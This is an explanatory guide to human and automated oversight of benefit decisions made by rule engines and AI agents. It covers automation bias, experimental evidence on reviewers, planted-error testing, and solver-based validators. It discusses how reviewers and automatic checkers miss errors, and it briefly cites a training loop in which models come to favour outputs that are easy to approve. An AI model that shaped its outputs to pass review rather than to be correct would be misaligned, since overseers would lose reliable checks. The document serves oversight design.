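The reviewer checks the result last because seeing it first can influence how she reads everything else. A well-designed screen would show the inputs and source documents first, then the trace, and then the result.

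### Approving, returning or overriding

When the official approves the refusal, it takes effect under her name. She should approve it only if she has done the checks, and the system should record which documents she opened.

The approver returns the case when she can't yet tell whether the output is right. She should state which fact is missing, who will get it and by when. The agency also needs a rule about interim payments, because returning a case could otherwise leave a family without money for as long as wrongly refusing it would.

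She overrides the output when the evidence already supports a different determination. Her reasons should identify the fact or term on which she and the software differ, and cite the evidence and the provision she relies on. In this case she might write that the employer's letter shows night shifts from 10 pm to 6 am, and that an adult who must sleep during the day cannot provide the care.

She should not get this result by changing "other adult at home" to "no". That would put false information on the record and hide the problem from the people who maintain the rules. Officials may be tempted to do it if the software has no override button. If the encoded meaning is wrong for every night worker, overriding one case helps only that claimant, so the agency has to correct the code and hold similar refusals in the meantime.

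### What approval can and cannot catch

Case-by-case approval is suited to catching errors that show up when someone compares a single case with information outside the software. The approver may spot a factual error by checking the source document, or an interpretation error by reading the provision alongside the claimant's circumstances. She can also notice an unusual case, such as a claimant who cares for a grandchild under an informal arrangement that the form doesn't mention.

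A reviewer adds nothing by recomputing the logic of an engine that applies its rules correctly. Suppose she works out **A or (B and not C) or D** by hand from the values on the screen and makes one mistake in 200 cases. The engine makes none, so every disagreement is her mistake. Her check can't reveal a wrong input or a misreading of the regulation, because she uses the same inputs and formula as the engine. Tests of the encoded rules have to catch misreadings before any claim arrives.

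She can spend the time she saves on the facts, where she has an advantage over the software, though officials may not use the time that way.

### Automation bias, anchoring and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. An approver with this bias might open the employer's letter, see that the other adult works nights, and still assume the system took that into account. Anchoring is a related effect: people are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. An anchored approver who has already read "refuse" may look for reasons why the refusal is right.

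Reviewers' skills decline over a longer period. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite research on reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking, and developers who become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to fix simple faults. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, the developer counts the approvals as successes, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve.

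A deterministic engine doesn't learn from approvals, but managers can mistake a high approval rate for proof that the rules work and cut review time as a result.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent's plan while it runs. This reply is less persuasive for deterministic outputs, which are short and come with a trace. The worry about losing skill applies more directly. An official who has not decided a claim by hand for three years may no longer know which clinics issue certificates late, or what a plausible shift pattern looks like. But much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns writing, coding and other work with AI tools, so it is uncertain how quickly benefit officials lose such knowledge.

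### What experiments show about people who review machines

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, roughly as an approver does.

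The researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as an approver does, the second comparison gave g = −0.27.

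People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

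This supports the order of checks above. A tested engine applies encoded rules better than an official does, so her involvement in that step will tend to do harm. Her involvement should help with interpreting an employer's letter, which she does better than the engine.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor by the same team, covers only generative AI and found a similar pattern across 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding is exploratory. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the team made small checks. The review excludes rule-based aids, so it is indirect evidence about deterministic systems. In both analyses,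 results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any one office.

Some experiments show more directly whether reviewers intervene in the cases that most need it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had participants monitor an algorithm's predictions of other people's performance. Participants adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst predictions.

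To test whether professionals would correct a biased system, the European Commission recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. Gaudeul reports in a paper on the same study that participants also overrode a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

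Other studies are more favourable to reviewers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so participants may still have relied too much on both. The civil servants also took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers think the scandal made them more alert.

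*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a working child protection agency, with 4,681 observations. Workers who could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate did not follow it mechanically. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The paper's simulations suggest that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. Approving an output is a different task, though, because the reviewer is given a finished determination to sign rather than a score to inform a choice.

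Judges do not seem especially deferential either. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decision making, describes a trial in which judges followed recommendations from the PSA, a risk score, 70% of the time, and several other studies with frequent overrides. Frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges cited in the review, only some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the relevant signals from information the algorithm did not have.

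The largest court experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of an AI assistant and training. Districts with more judges who had both the assistant and training in its use resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is reassuring about quality, but appeals only reveal errors that a losing party noticed and could afford to contest. The trial did not test how often the judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

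### A closer test: debt cases in Los Angeles

The experiment that most resembles an approver's work concerns default judgments, which a court can grant to a creditor when the person sued doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The students had ten minutes to check seven legal requirements in each case. In half of the 408 evaluations, they had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which marked each requirement as satisfied or not and linked its answer to highlighted lines in the case file.

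Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where the answer was hard to find in a long file; for example, errors about the balance owed fell by 62%. On six of the seven requirements, the assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

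Students with the assistant still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. One plausible reason for the good result is that checking a highlighted line takes less time than finding it. Linking each input on the screen to the line that supports it would help an approver in the same way. However, the assistant was a language model and the students were checking evidence it had gathered, so the experiment did not test how well people check an engine's logic.

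### Review in working offices

The court's own record was much worse. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92. No software recommended those judgments, so the missed defects show that reviewers under time pressure can approve nearly everything even without automation bias.

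The best-known automated example comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. Its PxDx system compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches for denial, which a company doctor then signed. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, used internal documents and interviews with former executives to report that doctors rejected claims without opening the files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. The figure usually quoted from their report is an average of about 1.2 seconds per claim. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so if the figure is right, the doctors approved the denials in name only.

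In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients who sued Cigna allege that its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to deny thousands of insurance claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true, but in spring 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the legal claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived, given Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

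A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August 2026 removed one named plaintiff, leaving two. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the parties asked the court for more time. They were still gathering evidence and arguing over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring their answers to a questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change it, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This commonly cited figure comes from early data publicised by the digital rights group Panoptykon.

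An override rate can't show by itself whether the clerks were rubber-stamping, though critics often treat a low one as proof that they were. Two offices could each handle 10,000 outputs and override 50, a rate of 0.5%. In one, the software might have made 50 errors and the reviewers caught them all. In the other, it might have made 1,000 errors and the reviewers missed 950. In a third office with the same rate, the software might have been right every time and all 50 overrides wrong. To tell these offices apart, someone has to find out which outputs were correct.

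### How many errors are left after review

Three numbers determine whether review improves accuracy. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

**e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first part measures the errors that reviewers miss, and the second measures the errors they introduce. Suppose e is 3% and d is 40%. Of 10,000 outputs, 300 are wrong, and reviewers correct 120 of them and miss 180. If f is 1%, they also overturn 97 of the 9,700 right outputs. That leaves 277 errors, or 2.77%, a small improvement on 3%. If f is 2%, they overturn 194 right outputs and leave 374 errors, or 3.74%, so review makes the office less accurate.

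In this example, review breaks even, correcting as many errors as it introduces, when f is about 1.24%. When the system is wrong 3% of the time, review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for review to help, because there are more right outputs to overturn by mistake.

This is why the most demanding form of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes reducing the risks that human intervention itself brings. Planners sometimes leave those risks out and are optimistic about d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When review covers only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions can reach the target if reviewers correct 60% of those errors,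 and 21 can if they correct all of them.

The Los Angeles experiment shows how much f can matter. Of the 204 evaluations in each group, 11 involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Someone who accepted every request would have been wrong to do so about 5% of the time. Unassisted students rejected 73% of the bad cases but also 18% of the good ones, so they made the wrong choice 19% of the time, compared with 10% for assisted students.

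By a simple count of errors, rubber-stamping would have done better than both groups. Few people would recommend it, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrongly rejected creditor may be able to prove the debt and try again, whereas a wrongful judgment can lead to someone losing part of their wages. Errors in benefits decisions also differ in the harm they do, so an agency should apply the formula separately to refusals and grants, and decide openly how many wrongful grants it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. The formula also assumes that whoever overturns a wrong output replaces it with the right one, and it doesn't account for delay.

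### Measuring d and f

An agency can estimate d by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. A small team takes closed cases whose correct determination is certain and introduces an error into each, for example by deleting a certificate from the recorded facts while leaving it in the file. The team puts these cases into the normal queue and counts how many the approvers return or override. Approvers should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests, and the team must stop the planted outputs from taking effect.

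The planted errors should resemble real ones. If half of the agency's real errors involve terms such as "can provide the care", a test made up only of missing certificates will give the wrong d. Reporting d separately for each kind of error will also make the results more useful. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors overall, from 29% of the small ones to 55% of the largest, and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If approvers performed the same way and acted on every disagreement, review would reduce errors only for a system that was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

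People may look harder when errors are as common as they were in *EduPanel*, where about a quarter of the ratings were wrong. An agency that plants errors should therefore do so rarely enough that the queue feels normal, even though it will then take months to collect a useful number.

Blind second decisions measure performance on real errors. The agency draws a random sample of cases, and a second official decides each one from the file without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. When the two officials disagree, or the second disagrees with the software, a senior panel settles the right answer. This method estimates e as well as d and f. The method is expensive, and if both officials share a misunderstanding of the law, the panel will never see the case.

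Sample size matters more for f than for d. If approvers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true d probably lies between about 30% and 50%. If they wrongly overturn 10 of 1,000 right outputs, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, a range that includes the 1.24% above which review does harm in the earlier example. The panel can estimate f with less work by re-examining every override, since these include all wrongful overturnings, along with a random sample of approvals to find missed errors.

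Agencies can also look for warning signs in ordinary logs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether approvers disagree less often late in a shift, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to any measure their managers use against them. For example, approvers who know that managers count opened documents can open them without reading them.

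### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct way to reduce anchoring is to have approvers decide before they see the output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. Deciding first takes nearly as long as deciding by hand, so an agency could limit it to the part that needs human judgement. The approver would record whether the other adult "can provide the care" before the screen shows what the software assumed. Approvers could also decide a random sample of whole cases this way to keep some practice.

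Common sense strongly supports limits on reviewers' workload, but the experimental evidence is thinner. In the Los Angeles study, research assistants with a detailed checklist took an average of 14 minutes on cases that court attorneys review in four. Over 30,000 requests a year, the difference is about 5,000 hours of work. The assistants rejected far more bad cases than the court did, but the study did not vary time and checklist separately. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the effort of an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of planted defects with one look-up per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. People may not follow the same curve. But a manager who sets a daily quota is in effect choosing the share of defects that reviewers catch, and should measure how many they miss under that quota.

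Warnings and training take fewer resources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made people less likely to take on an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. A notice that officials see 60 times a day may soon stop working. Mehmood and colleagues found that judges trained on their specific tool used it more for bounded tasks, such as improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to verify. Training approvers on the system's known failures, with examples from past overrides, would follow the same approach.

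The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while its 2026 successor found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Some explanations only make an answer more convincing. The Los Angeles study highlighted lines for students to check, which is a better model for an approval screen than a paragraph defending the refusal.

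Many systems ask for reasons only when an official overrides, which makes agreement easier. Requiring a reason for approvals too would remove that imbalance. None of the experiments above tested this remedy, so the argument for it relies on what is known about effort and incentives. However, officials who must explain every approval may paste the same sentence into each one, or override more often and raise f. An agency can try the requirement in one office and compare d and f with those in another. A short reason is enough if it must name the turning factor and the evidence for it. For example, an approver who has to write down why the other adult can look after the child will probably open the employer's letter to check.

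## Validating an agent's reasoning against a reference

An agent can argue for a wrong determination as fluently as for the right one. The claimant in the first worked example worked too few hours and has another adult at home to look after the child, but is exempt because of a certificate of unfitness for work. Suppose an office runs the claim through an agent on Monday and gets two pages about hours and childcare that end in a refusal. On Tuesday it runs the claim again, and the agent starts with the certificate and finds the claimant exempt.

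An official who saw only Monday's version would find accurate facts, genuine citations and no false sentence until the last. A rule trace would have helped her, because it lists A, B, C and D in the same order every time and a gap stands out. An agent chooses its own order, headings and stopping point, so even someone who has read hundreds of traces can't know where the certificate ought to appear. She needs something to compare the reasoning with that stays the same from case to case. (The comparison tests the reasons the agent wrote down, which may differ from what produced its answer.)

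### What to compare the reasoning with

| Reference | What it can test | What it can't test | Cost to build and maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether the agent dealt with every element | Whether it combined the elements correctly | Low: a lawyer edits the questions when the law changes |
| Decision tree | Whether the answers lead to the stated outcome | Combinations that nobody drew | Moderate: one new exception can mean redrawing several branches |
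| Encoded rules | Whether a conclusion follows from any combination of facts | Whether the facts are true, and what open terms mean | High: lawyers and programmers write the rules and retest them after each amendment |
| Dated graph of provisions | Whether a provision exists and was in force on a given date | Whether the agent applied it correctly | High: someone has to record every amendment with its dates |
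| Expert's model answer | Judgement, weight of evidence and quality of reasons | Cases that differ in a material fact | An expert's time for each case or type of case |

A checklist catches omissions with little effort. On Monday's refusal, for example, the question about a certificate would have had no answer. But an agent could answer all four questions correctly and then wrongly decide that the other adult cancels the certificate too. That reasoning would pass the checklist, and only a decision tree or encoded rules would expose the mistake.

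Encoding rules takes expert time even when the law is short. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, encoded three articles of Dutch bankruptcy law with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The articles govern when a practitioner can undo a transaction that harmed creditors. Encoding them showed exactly where someone still had to exercise judgement. It raised questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which day falls one year before 29 February. The team left terms that depend on case law as blanks for language models to fill in using past judgments. On ten test cases, the system handled most criteria reasonably well but struggled to determine whether the parties knew that creditors would lose out.

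A dated graph stores each provision as a separate item, linked to the statute it belongs to, its successive versions and the acts that changed it. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, explains that ordinary text search is a poor substitute because search tools for language models usually retrieve the passages closest in meaning to a question, and the old and new versions of a provision can be nearly identical. An amending act typically gives only the new wording, so finding the law as it stood on a past date requires applying each change in order. A provision can also enter into force on one date and apply from another. When a later law displaces an earlier one without mentioning it, de Martim argues that software should refer the case to a person instead of guessing.

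Of these references, only an expert's model answer can test judgement directly, but writing one can take as long as deciding the case. Boven and colleagues could annotate only ten cases for their final test. Offices will probably want to reserve model answers for a small set of typical and difficult claims. Two experts may also reach the same result through different reasoning, so departing from a model answer is weaker evidence of error than breaking an encoded rule.

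An office can combine references. For the invented benefit, it might use the four questions to check completeness, the encoded formula to check inferences, and a dated graph to check citations.

### Comparing a refusal line by line

The validator, usually with software, breaks the trace into assertions small enough that each is either right or wrong. She sorts them into facts about the case, statements of law, and inferences. Each fact needs a supporting document, and each statement of law needs a provision in the version that applied to the period of the claim. She then tests the inferences against the reference.

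A claim is *matching* if the source or reference supports it, *contradicting* if the source or reference rules it out, and *outside the reference* if neither is true. Contradicting claims and claims outside the reference go to a person.

Here is Monday's refusal, with invented regulation numbers. The claim is for March.

| Claim in the trace | Kind | Compared with | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The claimant worked 40 hours in March | Fact | Payslips | Matching |
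| 2. Regulation 4 requires 80 hours a month | Law | The text in force in March | Matching |
| 3. The claimant did not work enough hours | Inference | A is false | Matching |
| 4. The claimant cares for a four-year-old | Fact | Birth certificate and claim form | Matching |
| 5. The claimant's sister lives at the address and is home all day | Fact | The sister's statement | Matching |
| 6. The sister can provide the care | Inference | A term the encoded rules leave to an official | Outside |
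| 7. The exemption for carers does not apply | Inference | "B and not C" is false | Matching, if claim 6 stands |
| 8. The claimant is not exempt and fails the condition | Inference | A or (B and not C) or D | Contradicting |

Seven of the eight claims are true or defensible. The error is a missing line about D, and it becomes visible only when the software tries to derive the conclusion.

How the software marks claim 8 depends on where it gets its value for D, though the official sees the claim either way. If the software reads the certificate from the case file, D is true and the refusal contradicts the rules. If it works only from the trace, D has no value. The refusal would then follow only if D were false, which nobody has established, so the claim is outside the reference.

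Some software uses a weaker test that checks only whether a conclusion is *consistent* with the rules, meaning that the facts and the conclusion could all be true together. With D blank, this test would accept the refusal, because the claimant might have no certificate. To catch an ignored exemption, the software has to check whether the conclusion *follows* from the facts. The reference also has to state that the list of grounds is complete. Rules that only list ways to meet the condition can never prove that somebody fails it, so every refusal, even a correct one, would fall outside the reference.

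The official now has two claims to settle. For claim 6, she reads the sister's statement alongside regulation 5 and agrees that a healthy adult who is home all day can provide the care. For claim 8, she opens the certificate and confirms that it is genuine and covers March. She then returns the case to the agent with the missing fact or, if her powers allow it, makes the correct determination herself.

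She should also find out why D was missing. If the agent never opened the certificate, it had incomplete facts, and the fix may simply be to require it to open every document in the file. If it read the certificate but disregarded it, it made an application error, and similar refusals need checking. The agent's log of opened documents will often show which happened.

### What software compares and what the person decides

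Software is well suited to comparing one fixed thing with another. It can find a quoted passage in the regulation, check that the version covers the right dates, calculate the formula and list the elements that have no value, and it does this as well on the last case of the day as on the first.

Turning prose into claims is less dependable, because a language model normally has to do it. Suppose the sister says she is "usually" home and the software records C as true. The result can then be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. The official therefore needs to see the original sentence next to the claim drawn from it. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a research system, LexGuard, that makes this easier by linking every extracted fact to the words that support it.

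A language model used to compare an agent's reasoning with the reference may make errors of its own. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested three arrangements on legal reasoning: a model classifying cases directly, a model reasoning in formal logic by itself, and a model translating the text for a solver to evaluate. The model reasoning in formal logic was the most accurate, but it also misread formal statements, added unstated assumptions, and gave plausible classifications without running the solver. Using the solver gave more cautious results, because it accepted only conclusions that strictly followed.

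In validation, caution is worth some loss of accuracy because the official needs to know which steps have been proved. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives three reasons to trust a separate checking program: the program is small enough for people to inspect, the language model cannot influence it, and it uses solver methods known to be logically sound. These reasons do not apply to the translation that comes before the check.

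The person decides everything that the reference leaves open. She interprets "can provide the care", weighs conflicting evidence, and chooses whom to ask when a fact is missing. When the agent contradicts the reference, she decides whether the agent or the encoded rule is wrong. If the same kind of claim keeps falling outside the reference, she can ask the people who maintain it to add a question or a rule.

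### How much automatic checkers let through

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into logical rules that experts can edit and test. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver compares them with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation may contain errors, but describes the solver's step as mathematically sound if the translation is correct.

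The tool's main results closely match the marks above. "Valid" means that the answer follows from the rules, and "invalid" that it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means that the answer could be true or false depending on facts nobody has given. For a satisfiable answer, the tool supplies one scenario in which the answer holds and another in which it fails. For Monday's refusal, the two scenarios would differ in the certificate, so the official would know what to look for. If the language models produce conflicting translations, the tool reports that instead.

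*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example that resembles an overlooked exemption. A senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, judged the answer correct. But the solver found that the visitor could get in for about $35.34 by paying part of the price with discounted credits.

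The researchers, most of whom work for AWS, report "soundness" above 99%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that do not wrongly mark a statement as valid, so a checker that never marked anything valid would score 100%. On 1,689 statements adapted from a set of questions about UK government policy, the tool marked 179 as valid, and 10 of those (nearly 6%) were wrong. It recognised only 169 of the 1,131 statements that really were valid. If an office sent every statement the tool did not mark as valid to a person, that person would review 89% of the statements, most of them correct.

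| Checker | Valid statements it passed (of 1,131) | Other statements it passed (of 558) | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must all agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| The same tool with a single translation | 317 | 27 | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The tool let through far fewer wrong statements than Claude did, but also far fewer right ones. The statements it passed were only slightly more likely to be correct than those Claude passed. The solver's main advantage over a model acting as judge is its feedback, which identifies the rules behind a result and the facts on which an unsettled claim depends.

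*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating the whole procedure. The software translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and checks whether it follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The software marks any step that it still can't support as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable. Because it extracts the premises afresh from the source each time, the office has no encoded rules that an expert approved in advance, as it would with a fixed reference.

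Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80% of questions about US tax law correctly, and 15.2% of its reasoning traces passed every check. Of the traces that passed, 87% had the right answer. Out of 100 cases, about 15 would pass, including two with wrong answers. The other 85 would go to a person, who would find about 18 wrong answers and 67 right ones. Cases that failed the check were wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 13% for those that passed, so the check was only a weak guide to which cases needed attention. Newer models would probably translate and reason better than this one, which dates from 2024. An office considering such a tool should still ask how many right and wrong answers pass the check and how many fail it, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many cases people would have to review.

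AWS also notes that a "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. In its example, a student says that homework can be late because of a fake doctor's note, and the claim may pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. A forged certificate of unfitness could pass in the same way, although the tool is likely to list "fake" among the words it could not translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the tool reports findings without blocking anything, so the office has to build the step that holds a refusal until someone has looked at it.

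### Checking the explanation sent to the claimant

A validator can also test the explanation an agency gives a claimant, whatever kind of system made the determination. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, did this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They used OpenAI's o1 model to translate the state's eligibility manual into logical rules, each with a citation. They took agencies' explanations and the facts of each case from 50 published appeal decisions. A solver then checked whether the explanation, the facts and the outcome could all be true under the rules.

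One case concerned a man in San Diego County who lived alone. The county stopped his benefit because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rules. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" without changing the explanation. The solver reported a contradiction and identified the income provision.

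They repeated this reversal for all 50 cases, which gave 100 tests, and the solver was right in about 98% of them. It was less precise at naming the provisions at stake, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect. A reviewer would have a short list of provisions to read, some of them irrelevant.

Reversing the outcome makes an easy test, however, since an agency is unlikely to tell someone that they qualify because they earn too much. Wrongful refusals usually give a true reason but omit an exemption, as Monday's did. The San Diego decision states that the ordinary income test doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. The rule in the worked example lacks that exception, so a check against that rule alone would accept the same letter sent to a disabled person.

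The example also depends on choosing the right limit. The county used the standard limit of $1,354, while the researchers used $2,082, the limit for households in a special category. The man's income exceeded both. If it had been $1,800, the choice of limit would have decided the case, and the solver would have had to use whichever limit it was given. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe the system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their controlled cases leave out how several provisions and discretionary factors interact in practice.

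### Building the reference into the agent's work

A checker that runs after the agent has finished can only react to what the agent left out. Some designs make the agent work through the reference from the start, which gives it fewer chances to skip something.

In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each article of a regulation into code that specifies when the article applies, what it requires and how it affects other articles. GPT-5 also produced a checklist of the facts the code needs. For each new case, the software splits every question into four, covering who had to act, what they had to do, by when, and where the rule applies. A language model answers each with true, false or "absent", and the code works out the result. For the certificate, the questions might be whether it belongs to this claimant, whether it certifies unfitness for work, whether it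 covers March, and whether a doctor in the right jurisdiction issued it. Despite its name, the system doesn't audit in the sense used here.

Splitting the questions helped with judging timing. In one Korean case, an organisation told people about a data breach shortly after receiving the results of an investigation. However, the duty to notify them "without delay" had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. GPT-5 on its own misjudged the case, but the separate question about timing revealed the earlier start date.

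The researchers tested the system on 406 published decisions of South Korea's privacy regulator, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer the questions. The system found 80% of the violations the regulator had found. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real violations found with the share of reported violations that are real, was 55 out of 100, compared with 43 for the next best method. The system's 80% and 55 together imply that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real, so a person would have to reject more than half of them. With a much smaller model, its F1 score fell to 42.5, while the scores of rival logic-based methods fell to about 10. Moving the reasoning into the code evidently made the choice of model less important.

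Anyone copying the design faces two limitations. First, GPT-5 checked its own code over about ten rounds, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the meaning of the law. An expert still has to test it like any other encoded rules. Second, the system treats an absent fact as insufficient to prove a violation, which protects the organisation under investigation. In a benefit office, the same approach would count a missing certificate against the claimant, so the official should ask about each fact marked "absent" before refusing the claim.

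Having two agents argue opposite sides can also reduce omissions. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law, first called L4M and later L4L. One agent reads the case as a prosecutor and the other as a defence lawyer, and each lists facts and relevant statutes. Another model translates both lists into logic, and a solver removes any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet. If the statements conflict, the solver identifies the smallest set responsible, and the agent that supplied them must revise them. After three failed rounds, human lawyers can step in. In a benefit case, the agent arguing for the claimant would have a reason to look for a certificate.

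The evidence for this design is mixed. On general provisions, such as those on repeat offending and confession, L4L's F1 score was 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the best language model working alone. The score fell to 0.30 without the defence agent and to 0.15 without the solver. However, the three figures for the version without the solver are identical to those for GPT-4o with a search tool, so that version probably lacked more than the solver. L4L's predicted sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 17.3 months, slightly worse than the 16.0 months for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. When the researchers supplied the correct statutes, L4L had the smallest average difference, 12.1 months.

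In one case, the defendant had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver correctly found that the offence carried up to three years in prison. The system proposed two years, whereas the court had imposed one year and two months. Both sentences comply with the statute, and the encoded rules gave no basis for choosing between them.

Chen and colleagues also added facts to case descriptions to make new provisions apply. L4L recognised 56.3% of the resulting changes, barely more than the 55.9% that DeepSeek V3 recognised without a solver. This is disappointing, because overlooking a certificate is this sort of error. A solver can apply an exemption only after something has extracted the fact that triggers it.

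*Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) specifies the SAT-Graph interface, a set of commands that an agent uses to find the law in a dated graph of provisions. The agent first searches for the provision it needs and gets a ranked list of candidates, so an official can see which one it chose and which it passed over. Once it has chosen, the remaining steps are fixed, so the same provision, date and graph always return the same text, surrounding chapter and amendment history. The interface logs every command.

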